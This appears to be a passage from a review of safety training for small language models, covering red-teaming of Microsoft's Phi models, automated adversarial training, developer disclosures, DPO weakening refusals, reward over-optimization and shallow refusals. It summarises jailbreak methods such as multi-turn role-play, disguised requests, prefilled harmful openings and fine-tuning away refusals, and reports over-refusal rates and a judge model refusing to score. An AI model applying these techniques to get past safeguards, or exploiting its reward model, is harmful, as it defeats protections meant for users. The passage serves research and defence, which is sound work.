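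Using role-play over several turns, the testers could still get the model to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English. They built some of the role-plays around Dutch and Chinese culture, but the model produced similar content when they used English. The weakness therefore seems to lie in how the model handles long role-plays, so translating more refusals into Dutch or Chinese would probably not fix it.

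However, these testers worked with Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture of 16 experts that is much larger than a small language model. For the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini, Microsoft published only automated results. When a simulated user asked for harmful content, 0.6% of the English samples reached a severity of at least 3 out of 7. The rate in seven other languages ranged from 0.7% in German to 1.6% in Spanish.

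Refusal rates varied much more. Microsoft gave Phi-3.5-mini about 2,800 malicious prompts in each of five languages. The model refused 86 to 88% of them in French, German and Spanish, 69% in Chinese and 60% in Japanese. Many of the other answers may have been harmless, but the model seems to have been less likely to recognize malicious requests in Chinese and Japanese, or less likely to refuse the ones it recognized.

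Another test also suggests that the small model has trouble recognizing harm. Microsoft had both Phi-3.5 models rate the toxicity of about 1,000 prompts per language and compared their ratings with people's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Phi-3.5-mini scored between 0.16 and 0.21, and the larger model between 0.25 and 0.38. A model that is bad at rating toxic text might still refuse harmful requests, but it may be relying on superficial cues to do so.

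Microsoft did not test extensively in languages with less training data, and it warns that safety training in English may carry over less well to them.

### Repairs in Phi-4-Mini

Microsoft used almost the same process for Phi-4-Mini, released in 2025. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes one main improvement, which was that Microsoft used GPT-4o-mini to translate its safety data into all the main languages the model supports, and verified the translations. A red team again examined the model during training, and Microsoft wrote new data in response to the team's findings.

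Microsoft then had GPT-4o simulate hostile conversations and judge the answers for violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate. Microsoft repeated the test with known jailbreaks added to the user's prompts. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over the four categories. The last column averages Microsoft's results for German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese.

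| Model | English | English with known jailbreaks | Seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini 3.8B | 3.75% | 1.25% | 3.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 4% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 8% | 4.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.25% | 14% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.25% | 5.25% | 4.1% |

Translating the safety data seems to have helped. Phi-3.5-mini did 2.6 percentage points worse in other languages than in English, while Phi-4-Mini did only 0.2 points worse. English results hardly changed between the two models, so a general improvement in safety is a less likely explanation. But Microsoft also changed other parts of the training and did not train a version of Phi-4-Mini without the translated data.

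Jailbreaks made every other model in the table more harmful but made Phi-4-Mini less harmful. Microsoft says the model seems to detect the jailbreak and become more cautious. If so, the result may not extend to new attacks. Publicly known jailbreaks often have a recognizable form, and the red team had been using such jailbreaks since Phi-3. A model can learn to refuse prompts that look like them and remain vulnerable to an attack that looks like ordinary conversation.

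The red team's findings on a sister model, the 5.6-billion-parameter Phi-4-Multimodal, suggest the same. In the automated test with known jailbreaks, only 2.25% of that model's answers were harmful. Yet the red team found it susceptible to persuasion, mostly in French and Italian, and to manipulation of the conversation's context. The automated test did not reveal this weakness, but it is unclear how serious it is because Microsoft does not give rates for these attacks.

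The results for Phi-3.5-mini also show that a small model may not share the strengths of a larger one from the same family. Red-teamers had found Phi-3.5-MoE robust to common jailbreaks, but known jailbreaks raised Phi-3.5-mini's rate of harmful answers from 4% to 7.5%.

The English rates without jailbreaks are too close together to rank the models. Microsoft does not say how many conversations it used. If each average came from 400 conversations, the margin of error on a rate of 4% would be about two percentage points, more than the largest gap in that column. The difference between 1.25% and 14% under jailbreaks is much less likely to be due to chance.

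These rates also can't be compared with Microsoft's earlier ones. The same model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.6% for harmful content in the 2024 test and 4% in the 2025 test. Microsoft had changed the evaluation software, and the earlier figure left out the milder harms.

Some repairs don't require more training. Microsoft tested whether Phi-4-Multimodal, which accepts speech, would guess sensitive facts about speakers, such as their religion or medical conditions, from their voices. It did so on 27% of the test prompts. Adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that an app gives the model before the user's request, cut this to 0.4%. This repair is quick, but it works only if each app's developer includes the instruction.

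### A cycle without human labels

Microsoft's cycle needs a red team and people to check the results, which a small company may not be able to afford. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, automated a similar cycle for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The researchers, who work at a Samsung research institute in Bangalore, call their method Self-MOA, for self multi-objective alignment. They ran it for 15 rounds, each with these steps:

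1. The system samples 1,000 prompts from a pool that starts with 12,400 harmful requests.
2. One helper model writes a variation of each prompt, and another disguises its purpose. The system discards variations that are too similar to earlier ones.
3. The model in training answers each prompt several times. Llama Guard 3 scores the answers for safety, and a 13-billion-parameter model called UltraLM scores them for helpfulness.
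4. If a prompt gets an answer that is both unsafe and helpful, the system saves it to retrain the helper models. Later attacks therefore concentrate on what this particular model gets wrong.
5. The system pairs answers whose scores differ enough and saves the pairs as preference data.

Whenever the system has collected about 1,000 pairs, it trains the model on them with a variant of DPO that handles both helpfulness and safety. In each pair, the preferred answer is the one with the higher helpfulness score. Training pushes the model toward that answer more strongly if its safety score is also higher, and less strongly if its safety score is lower. Saha and colleagues gave safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness a weight of 0.01.

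The cycle uses no human preference labels, but people wrote the 300 disguised requests that the second helper model first learned from.

Saha and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The released versions of these models refuse some harmful requests, so the researchers first removed this behavior by fine-tuning each model on 15,582 harmful questions and answers. The models' average scores on general ability tests changed by less than 1%, which shows that an owner can easily remove a small model's refusals without making it less useful.

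The researchers compared Self-MOA with these stripped models and with models they trained using the same algorithm on PKU-RLHF, a dataset of about 70,000 human-labeled pairs. Self-MOA used between one-sixth and one-eleventh as much data.

On six sets of harmful prompts, 718 prompts in all, Self-MOA's average safety score was 41.2% better than that of the stripped models and 17.1% better than that of the models trained on human labels. On SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 harmful questions, the improvements were 35.0% and 12.3%. These percentages are changes in the average grade from a scoring model, so the number of harmful answers didn't necessarily fall by the same amount.

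The models' helpfulness scores on harmless prompts also fell by 4.1% from those of the stripped models, slightly less than the 4.8% drop with human labels. Scores on general ability tests rose on average, but accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell for all four models, by 0.8 to 5.1 percentage points.

### How much Self-MOA depends on its judges

During training, two automated judges, Llama Guard 3 and UltraLM, determine which prompts count as successful attacks and which answers become preference pairs. If Llama Guard 3 can't detect a type of harm, the system never registers it as a fault, no matter how many rounds of attacks it runs. In Microsoft's cycle, a person could notice the problem and write new data.

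For the final tests, Saha and colleagues used two scoring models different from the judges used in training. This makes it less likely that the trained models had only learned to score well with those judges. But all of the judges could still make the same mistakes, and the researchers caution that the improvements reflect the evaluators' definition of safety.

People also rated each model's answers to 30 prompts for safety and helpfulness, with one rater per answer. On a scale where 5 is best, the average safety score was 2.57 for the stripped models, 3.24 with human labels and 3.50 with Self-MOA.

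Self-MOA's lead over human labels comes entirely from Gemma-2-2B, which scored 3.20 with Self-MOA and 2.13 with human labels. On the other three models, the averages were 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for human labels. Training on human labels barely changed Gemma-2-2B from its stripped score of 2.10, so that training run may have gone badly. The ratings suggest that Self-MOA is about as good as human labels rather than better, which would still be useful because it needs much less data.

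The experiment doesn't show whether Self-MOA would make a released model safer, because every comparison starts from a model without refusals. Saha and colleagues warn that the method may perform differently on a model that already has safety training, so a company that wants to improve an existing model would have to test the method on that model.

### What developers disclose

Few outsiders can repeat all of a developer's red-teaming, so they depend on what the developer publishes. Microsoft gives rates by category, by language and with jailbreaks. On XSTest, it found that Phi-4-Mini refused 93.5% of unsafe prompts and 20.8% of safe ones. It also tested small models from Meta and Alibaba in the same way, which allows a direct comparison. However, Microsoft competes with both companies, and the models it tested from them date from 2024. Alibaba has since released newer ones, including Qwen3.5-4B.

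Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) followed in July and describes automated and human safety tests. Google DeepMind writes that models of all sizes "produced minimal policy violations", are much safer than Gemma 3, and seldom refuse without good reason. If this is right, the smallest model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, is nearly as safe as the one with 31 billion.

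But Google DeepMind gives no numbers to support this. "Minimal" could mean 0.1% for the largest model and 2% for the smallest. The same report scores each of the five sizes on dozens of ability tests. On MMLU Pro, for example, accuracy falls from 85.2% for the largest model to 60.0% for the smallest. A similar table for safety would show whether refusals weaken less than knowledge does as the models shrink.

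Like Google DeepMind, Apple publishes no safety rates, but it describes its methods in more detail. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) covers an on-device model with about 3 billion parameters. Apple sorts sensitive content into 6 categories and 58 subcategories, and tests both the model and each feature that uses it. The model's test sets cover high-risk subjects in the tasks people will use it for, such as summarizing and brainstorming. Automatic graders and people inside and outside the company scored the answers. Testers also attacked the features to find risks specific to each region. Apple reports "significant progress" on safety for its 2026 models but gives no figures.

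The table compares what the three developers reported in these documents.

| | Microsoft, Phi-4-Mini | Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 | Apple, on-device models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Violence, sexual content, self-harm, hate | Child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech, harassment | 58 subcategories, including slurs, controversial topics and stereotypes |
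| Human testing | Independent red team | Human evaluations | Graders inside and outside Apple, red-teaming by region |
| Rate of harmful answers | By category and language | "Minimal", no figures | No figures |
| Results under jailbreaks | Rates for known jailbreaks | None | None |
| Over-refusal | Rate on XSTest | "Low", no figures | No figures |

Apple has one advantage over the developers of open models in repairing faults, because it controls the operating system. While it works on the next version of the model, it can put terms connected with a newly discovered risk on a list for special handling. For example, a writing tool might show a warning when a prompt contains a slur.

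In an outside test of Apple's on-device model, AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) found bias that refusal training would not address. The model's summaries of 200 generated news stories mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was White, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. In another test, with 70,000 ambiguous scenarios about people at work, 77% of the summaries assigned a pronoun to a particular profession, and 67% of those assignments followed gender stereotypes. Apple's own list of sensitive content includes stereotypes, but without published results, nobody outside the company can tell whether Apple missed this bias in testing or found it and released the model anyway.

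## RLHF and DPO on small models

A red team's findings make a model safer only if training uses them to change the model's behavior. SFT trains a model on good answers, while RLHF and DPO also use bad ones. Some small models refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO than before it, even though training on both kinds of answers seems well suited to teaching refusals.

### RLHF step by step

Anthropic trained seven models with RLHF, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

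The first step was to collect people's choices between answers. Crowdworkers talked with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, that offered two answers at each turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, so the data recorded the other answer as preferred.

The researchers then fitted a reward model to these choices. A reward model reads a conversation and gives the last answer a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

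P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

In the last step, the language model answered about half a million prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm maximized

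r − λ · KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. For each answer the model now writes, take the logarithm of its present probability divided by its probability at the start. KL is the average of these logarithms. The penalty discourages odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, and KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1. A difference of 0.1 in reward moves the predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

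RLHF takes a lot of memory because the usual algorithm keeps four models loaded: the one in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates expected reward (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). If each has 2 billion parameters at 16 bits, the weights alone take 16 GB.

### AI feedback in place of human feedback

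Collecting human preference labels is slow and expensive, so developers of small models often use larger models to produce them instead, as in Self-MOA. The later training steps are the same either way.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, reduces the human part to writing a short list of principles. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried a version of it on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

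1. Zhang fine-tuned the base model on a public dataset of instructions and answers, so that it could hold a conversation.
2. The model answered harmful questions, criticized each answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of the rewritten answers.
3. The new model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. Zhang used 5,000 of these pairs for DPO.

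Zhang left out the roughly 3% of pairs in which GPT-4o could not choose between the answers. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate (the share of requests the model answered harmfully) fell from 71% after the first step to 42% at the end.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers used a similar method, with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

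The second step relies on the small model to recognize harm in its own answers. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested this ability in four models after removing their refusals. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama-3.1 identified it more often but tended to add a warning and leave the harmful content in place. A developer could have a larger model write the critiques instead, as Zhang did with the choices.

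However, large models can also fail as judges. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe the safety training of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. The large model they used as a judge refused to score any answer to two of the six safety questions in one benchmark. If a judge did this while choosing between answers for training, the most sensitive requests would quietly drop out of the data.

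### DPO and its loss

DPO can skip the reward model because the last step of RLHF has a best possible solution with a simple form. With β in place of λ, the ideal model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β · log(π / π_ref) + a constant for each request,

where π is the answer's probability under the ideal model and π_ref its probability under the starting model. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the formula for human preferences uses only differences. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model's scores. If y⁺ is the preferred answer to request x and y⁻ the rejected one, the DPO loss is

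L = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

where π is now the model in training.

Each logarithm, called a log-ratio, is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. Both log-ratios start at 0, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training brings the log-ratios to +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one, the difference is 5, β times the difference is 0.5, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

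Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also differ by 5, so they give the same loss, but the preferred answer has become less likely. The table shows both outcomes, assuming the preferred and rejected answers each began with a probability of 10%.

| | Log-ratios | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 and 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer gains | +2 and −3 | 73.9% | 0.5% | 25.6% | 0.47 |
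| Both answers lose | −1 and −6 | 3.7% | 0.02% | 96.3% | 0.47 |

The DPO loss works the same way on real answers, even though they are long and any exact wording has a tiny probability. It compares only two answers, so if both are refusals and both become less likely, some of the lost probability may shift to harmful answers.

### How DPO can weaken refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same refusal worded differently, but the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most.

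This happens because of how models represent words. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that partly encodes its meaning. DPO pushes the model's output in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the tokens are similar, like "No" and "Never", the subtraction cancels what they share, and the remainder can point toward an unrelated word or even an opposite one.

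For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the most trouble:

CHES = ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖².

Here h⁺ is the sum of the vectors the model computes as it reads the preferred answer, and h⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The first term, an inner product, is large when the two sums point the same way. A high score means the model represents the answers as similar, even if their wording differs. The researchers sorted a general preference dataset by this score and trained three models on different parts of it. Preferred answers lost more probability when the score was higher. A simple count of the differences in wording did not predict this loss.

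They then tested whether the problem affects safety. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to each unsafe request in a set, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model ranked the answers when both had the same label. Because both models already refused most of the requests, more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on requests the models had not trained on. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a conflict between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

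Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop and made the models refuse more often. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the preferred answer, to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less.

This matters for any developer who runs several rounds of training, because as a model learns to refuse, more of the pairs drawn from its answers to harmful requests will compare one refusal with another.

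### Small models with and without DPO

In their test of 59 small models, Wang and colleagues compared models that had only SFT with counterparts that also had DPO. The table gives attack success rates for three such pairs. The averages cover 12 tests, one of which uses direct requests.

| Model | Direct requests, SFT only | Direct requests, SFT + DPO | Average, SFT only | Average, SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
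| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6% | 45.7% | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61.4% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

MiniCPM-2B answered 32 of 70 plain harmful questions after DPO, up from 13 before, which is far more than chance would explain. The other two pairs show no clear difference on direct requests. With 70 questions, the 10-point gap for H2O-Danube2 is within the margin of error of about 16 points. The averages are worse after DPO in all three pairs, but the results are not worse under every attack. Under an attack that escalates over several turns, MiniCPM-2B had the same rate with and without DPO, while H2O-Danube2's rate was lower with DPO (32.9%) than without it (44.3%).

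The models trained with DPO often began by refusing and then complied, which Wang and colleagues call "compliance drift". They suggest this happened because the preference data rewarded general helpfulness and contained too few harmful requests. A model that learns from such data to favor full, cooperative answers may also comply with requests it used to refuse.

Phi-3-mini fits this explanation. It also went through DPO, but Microsoft included safety examples in the DPO data, and the model gave harmful answers to only 10 of the same 70 questions (14.3%). However, Phi-3-mini also differs from MiniCPM-2B in pretraining, SFT data and size. Wang and colleagues had no version of Phi-3-mini without DPO, so they could not check whether DPO made it safer or less safe.

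There is little evidence from even smaller models. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained OPT-350M on Anthropic's human preference data. A reward model rated 21 of the base model's 50 answers to harmful prompts as harmless, compared with 24 after SFT, 18 after DPO and 22 after both. These differences could all be due to chance. The share of helpful answers to ordinary prompts rose from 22% to 66% after SFT and DPO combined, so the training did change the model.

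### Does data coverage matter more than the algorithm?

If missing safety data is the problem, the same algorithm should produce safe or unsafe models depending on the data. Bai and colleagues' experiments support this. Their models trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is because a reward model trained mainly on choices about helpfulness usually preferred the more harmful answer, so it did much worse than chance at predicting choices about harm. Small reward models were also more sensitive to the mix of the two kinds of data, so the balance probably matters more when everything in the process is small.

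A more recent comparison also shows how much the data and the reward can matter. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 that had gone through reinforcement learning without SFT. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests, compared with 10.3% for a version trained on following instructions and 55.7% for one trained on general tasks.

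DPO can also work well when the data covers safety. In *SafeEvo* (2026), ordinary DPO on safety data lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 50.3% to 17.0% in one model, from 39.6% to 16.4% in another and from 34.0% to zero in a third. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 34.8% in the third model, compared with increases of only 2 and 4 percentage points in the other two.

By contrast, DPO reduced over-refusal in a study of the Hausa language. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless requests after SFT. DPO on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer lowered this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test.

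But coverage alone is not enough. All the requests in Razin and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, and the models still lost many of their refusals. Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times across two generations of Manacá-1B, once with pairs from the harmful part of a Portuguese dataset, and the model kept complying with harmful requests each time. In one attempt, the reward margin reached a perfect 1.0 during training, but the model's output did not change, possibly because DPO only compares the two answers it is given. If the model would never have written either answer, it can learn to tell them apart without changing what it does write.

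SFT on dedicated safety examples worked where DPO had failed. Menezes and colleagues tested the final model on 218 harmful requests. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its safety rate was 94.1%, above the upper end for each of four other Portuguese models. They also varied the share of ordinary examples in the training mix from 10% to 60% and found the best balance between safety and over-refusal at 40 to 50%.

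However, SFT can be less safe than reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared the two methods for training models on reasoning problems. SFT made the models considerably more harmful, while reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers caused no detectable change, though this doesn't prove there was none. The subject matter was similar, and the difference came from the algorithm.

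Results for DPO on one developer's models are mixed. *OLMo* (2024) reports that DPO cut the toxicity of a 7-billion-parameter model on ToxiGen, a hate speech test, from 14.4% to 1.7%. In the later OLMo 3, Latif and colleagues found that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both main versions they tracked across training stages. In the version without long reasoning, the rate rose from 3.0% after SFT to 3.9% after DPO and reinforcement learning on one benchmark, and from 4.8% to 9.8% on another. The results are not directly comparable, because the first test measured hateful text and the later ones measured compliance with harmful requests.

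Data coverage is therefore a good explanation for why general-purpose DPO can weaken refusals, but how the pairs are built also matters. The data should include harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a clearly different harmful answer, preferably ones the model might have written itself. A decisive test of the coverage explanation would run DPO twice on the same SFT model, once with harmful requests in the pairs and once without, rather than compare MiniCPM-2B with Phi-3-mini.

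### The alignment tax

Safety and preference training can make a model worse at other things. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this loss as

F = C(before) − C(after),

where C is the model's average score on a set of general ability tests. A positive F is an alignment tax.

Bai and colleagues found that the tax depended on model size. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the scores of small models, a tax the researchers called "severe", but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. When the prompt included worked examples, the two large models did about as well as they had before RLHF.

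*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a review of how safety changes with model size, puts the size at which the alignment tax disappears at about 10 billion parameters. This figure is imprecise because each of Bai and colleagues' models was about four times the size of the next one down, so the tax could have disappeared anywhere between roughly 3 and 13 billion.

Size may not have been the only cause. The reward models were trained almost entirely on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so a small model's answers were unlike most of their training data. Small models are also more likely to forget old skills as they learn new ones. Canale notes that in InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, mixing some pretraining text into RLHF greatly reduced the tax. Small models are now trained on far more text than was usual in 2022, so the old results are a poor guide to what a current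 model will lose.

Newer tests mostly find little loss of general ability. In *SafeEvo*, ordinary DPO changed scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by no more than a quarter of a percentage point. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared training methods across model sizes and found that none reduced general ability. It also found that SimPO, a variant of DPO, was the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The study measured mathematics rather than safety, but this result is a reason not to choose a method for a small model by testing it on a larger one.

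A general average can hide a large loss on one task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO and an added SFT term on questions about company filings, then tested it on three tasks that require an exact format:

- extracting details from a passage: accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points
- writing a structured command for a search tool: down 3.52 points
- sorting a question into one of five categories: down 30 points

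Each figure averages eight training runs. The sorting task may have suffered most because it calls for a bare label, while most of the preferred answers in the training data were around 200 words long. Yuan treats this as a hypothesis because there were only three tasks. The preference pairs had nothing to do with safety, but training on refusals with long, polite explanations could plausibly have a similar effect on an app that expects one-word output.

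The scoring method can also make training appear to reduce accuracy when it hasn't. Partway through training, the model scored 61.6% on the extraction task under strict matching. It had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and when Yuan counted these as the same, accuracy was 98.8%.

Zhang's constitutional training of Llama 3 8B more clearly hurt the model's performance. Its average score on MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations out of 10, fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. The score fell by 19% in the second turn, compared with 3% in the first. The final model sometimes got stuck repeating a polite closing line at the end of an answer. Zhang traced this to the rewritten answers used for SFT, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis.

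Zhang concludes that small models may be unable to improve themselves because their own output is too poor to learn from. Anthropic's original 52-billion-parameter model did not have this problem. But Zhang did not train a larger model on the same data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the emojis in that data. Filtering them out would be easy, and Zhang recommends having another model clean the data before training.

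### Over-optimizing a weak reward model

A reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, a problem researchers call over-optimization.

To test whether language models learn to exploit quirks in a reward model, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained language models to score well with one reward model and used the other as a check. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit its quirks. With larger reward models, this happened later in training. When small language models were trained with equally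 small reward models, their answers eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

This is less of a problem for small language models than it may seem, because the reward model never runs on the user's phone. A developer can train a small language model against a much larger reward model, as Bai and colleagues did. Their small models were harder to train stably, but even those less than a fiftieth the size of the largest improved.

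DPO can over-optimize a model even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Canale cites an experiment in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one under DPO and similar methods. With DPO, the developer can't reduce over-optimization by using a larger reward model, because the small model's own probabilities serve as the reward.

Yuan's 2026 experiment gives an example of this in a current small model. The margin, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, grew to about 7 during training. Over 96% of that growth came from making the rejected answers less likely, while the preferred answers hardly became more likely. Most of the damage to the model's performance on the sorting task came early, as the margin rose from 1 to 3. Yuan doesn't claim that the growing margin caused the damage, but a developer watching only the preference loss would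 have seen steady improvement over that period, from 0.31 to 0.05.

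## Teaching a small model to reason about safety

SFT and DPO teach a model which answers to give but not how to judge whether a request is harmful, which helps explain why disguised requests get past its refusals. One remedy is to train the model to write out its reasoning about safety before it answers. In some experiments this made small models much harder to jailbreak, but it also makes answers longer, and the benefit varies widely between models.

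### Why refusals can be shallow

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. The paper studied Llama-2 and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters. The safety-trained Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

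Qi and colleagues tested how much depends on these openings by making every answer from the base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by the help that was refused, so safety training can look successful even if it only makes such openings likely. The researchers found signs that it does little more than this. Along harmful answers, the trained and base models' token probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

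The usual training methods don't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write examples for SFT don't write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers written by the model being trained, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the trained model gets no practice at stopping later. If an answer does begin harmfully, the model tends to continue it. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the harmful opening grew longer.

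Training can also make refusals deeper without teaching the model to reason. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal, which often made the model more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged preference training that suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as standard DPO, and the effect persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

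Evidence also suggests that models have the information they need to stop a harmful answer, even when they continue it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined activations partway through harmful answers and found faint signs of harm in the tokens the model was writing. The signs were clear when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and they became clearer as the answer went on.

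### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used it on its o-series reasoning models, which are large. For a small model, a larger reasoning model acts as the teacher. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, set out the steps:

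1. The developer collects requests, labels each with a type of harm, and writes a policy for each type. The self-harm policy, for example, tells the model to refuse instructions, respond with compassion and suggest a helpline.
2. The teacher receives a request together with the relevant policy. It writes out its reasoning, citing the policy, and then an answer.
3. The developer deletes the policy and keeps the request, the reasoning and the answer.
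4. A judge model checks the answers, and the developer discards the examples that fail.
5. The student learns by SFT to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone.

Deleting the policy lets the finished model answer without first processing pages of rules, which would be slow on a phone. But the model has to reproduce the right rule from its weights, and a small model may produce the wrong one.

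A developer can add reinforcement learning after the last step. BlueDot, an organization that runs AI safety courses, explains that a judge model then scores the answers against the written rules, so no human labelers are needed.

The student's loss is the SFT formula, but y is longer because it contains the reasoning followed by the answer. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses to plain harmful requests averaged 24 tokens after refusal training and 308 after deliberative alignment. If the training examples had similar lengths, more than nine-tenths of the terms in the student's loss came from the reasoning.

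### EASE, a version for small models

Deliberative alignment may require reasoning that a small model can't learn, and it makes the model reason about every request, even one to add two numbers. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) tries to fix both problems. It uses "shallow" more broadly than Qi and colleagues do, to mean any training in which the model refuses without reasoning first.

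To choose a teacher model, Shi and colleagues first sampled 10,000 jailbreak requests from the public dataset STAR-41K. They had several candidate teachers write reasoning and answers for these requests, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on each teacher's output. They then tested the copies on 250 disguised harmful requests.

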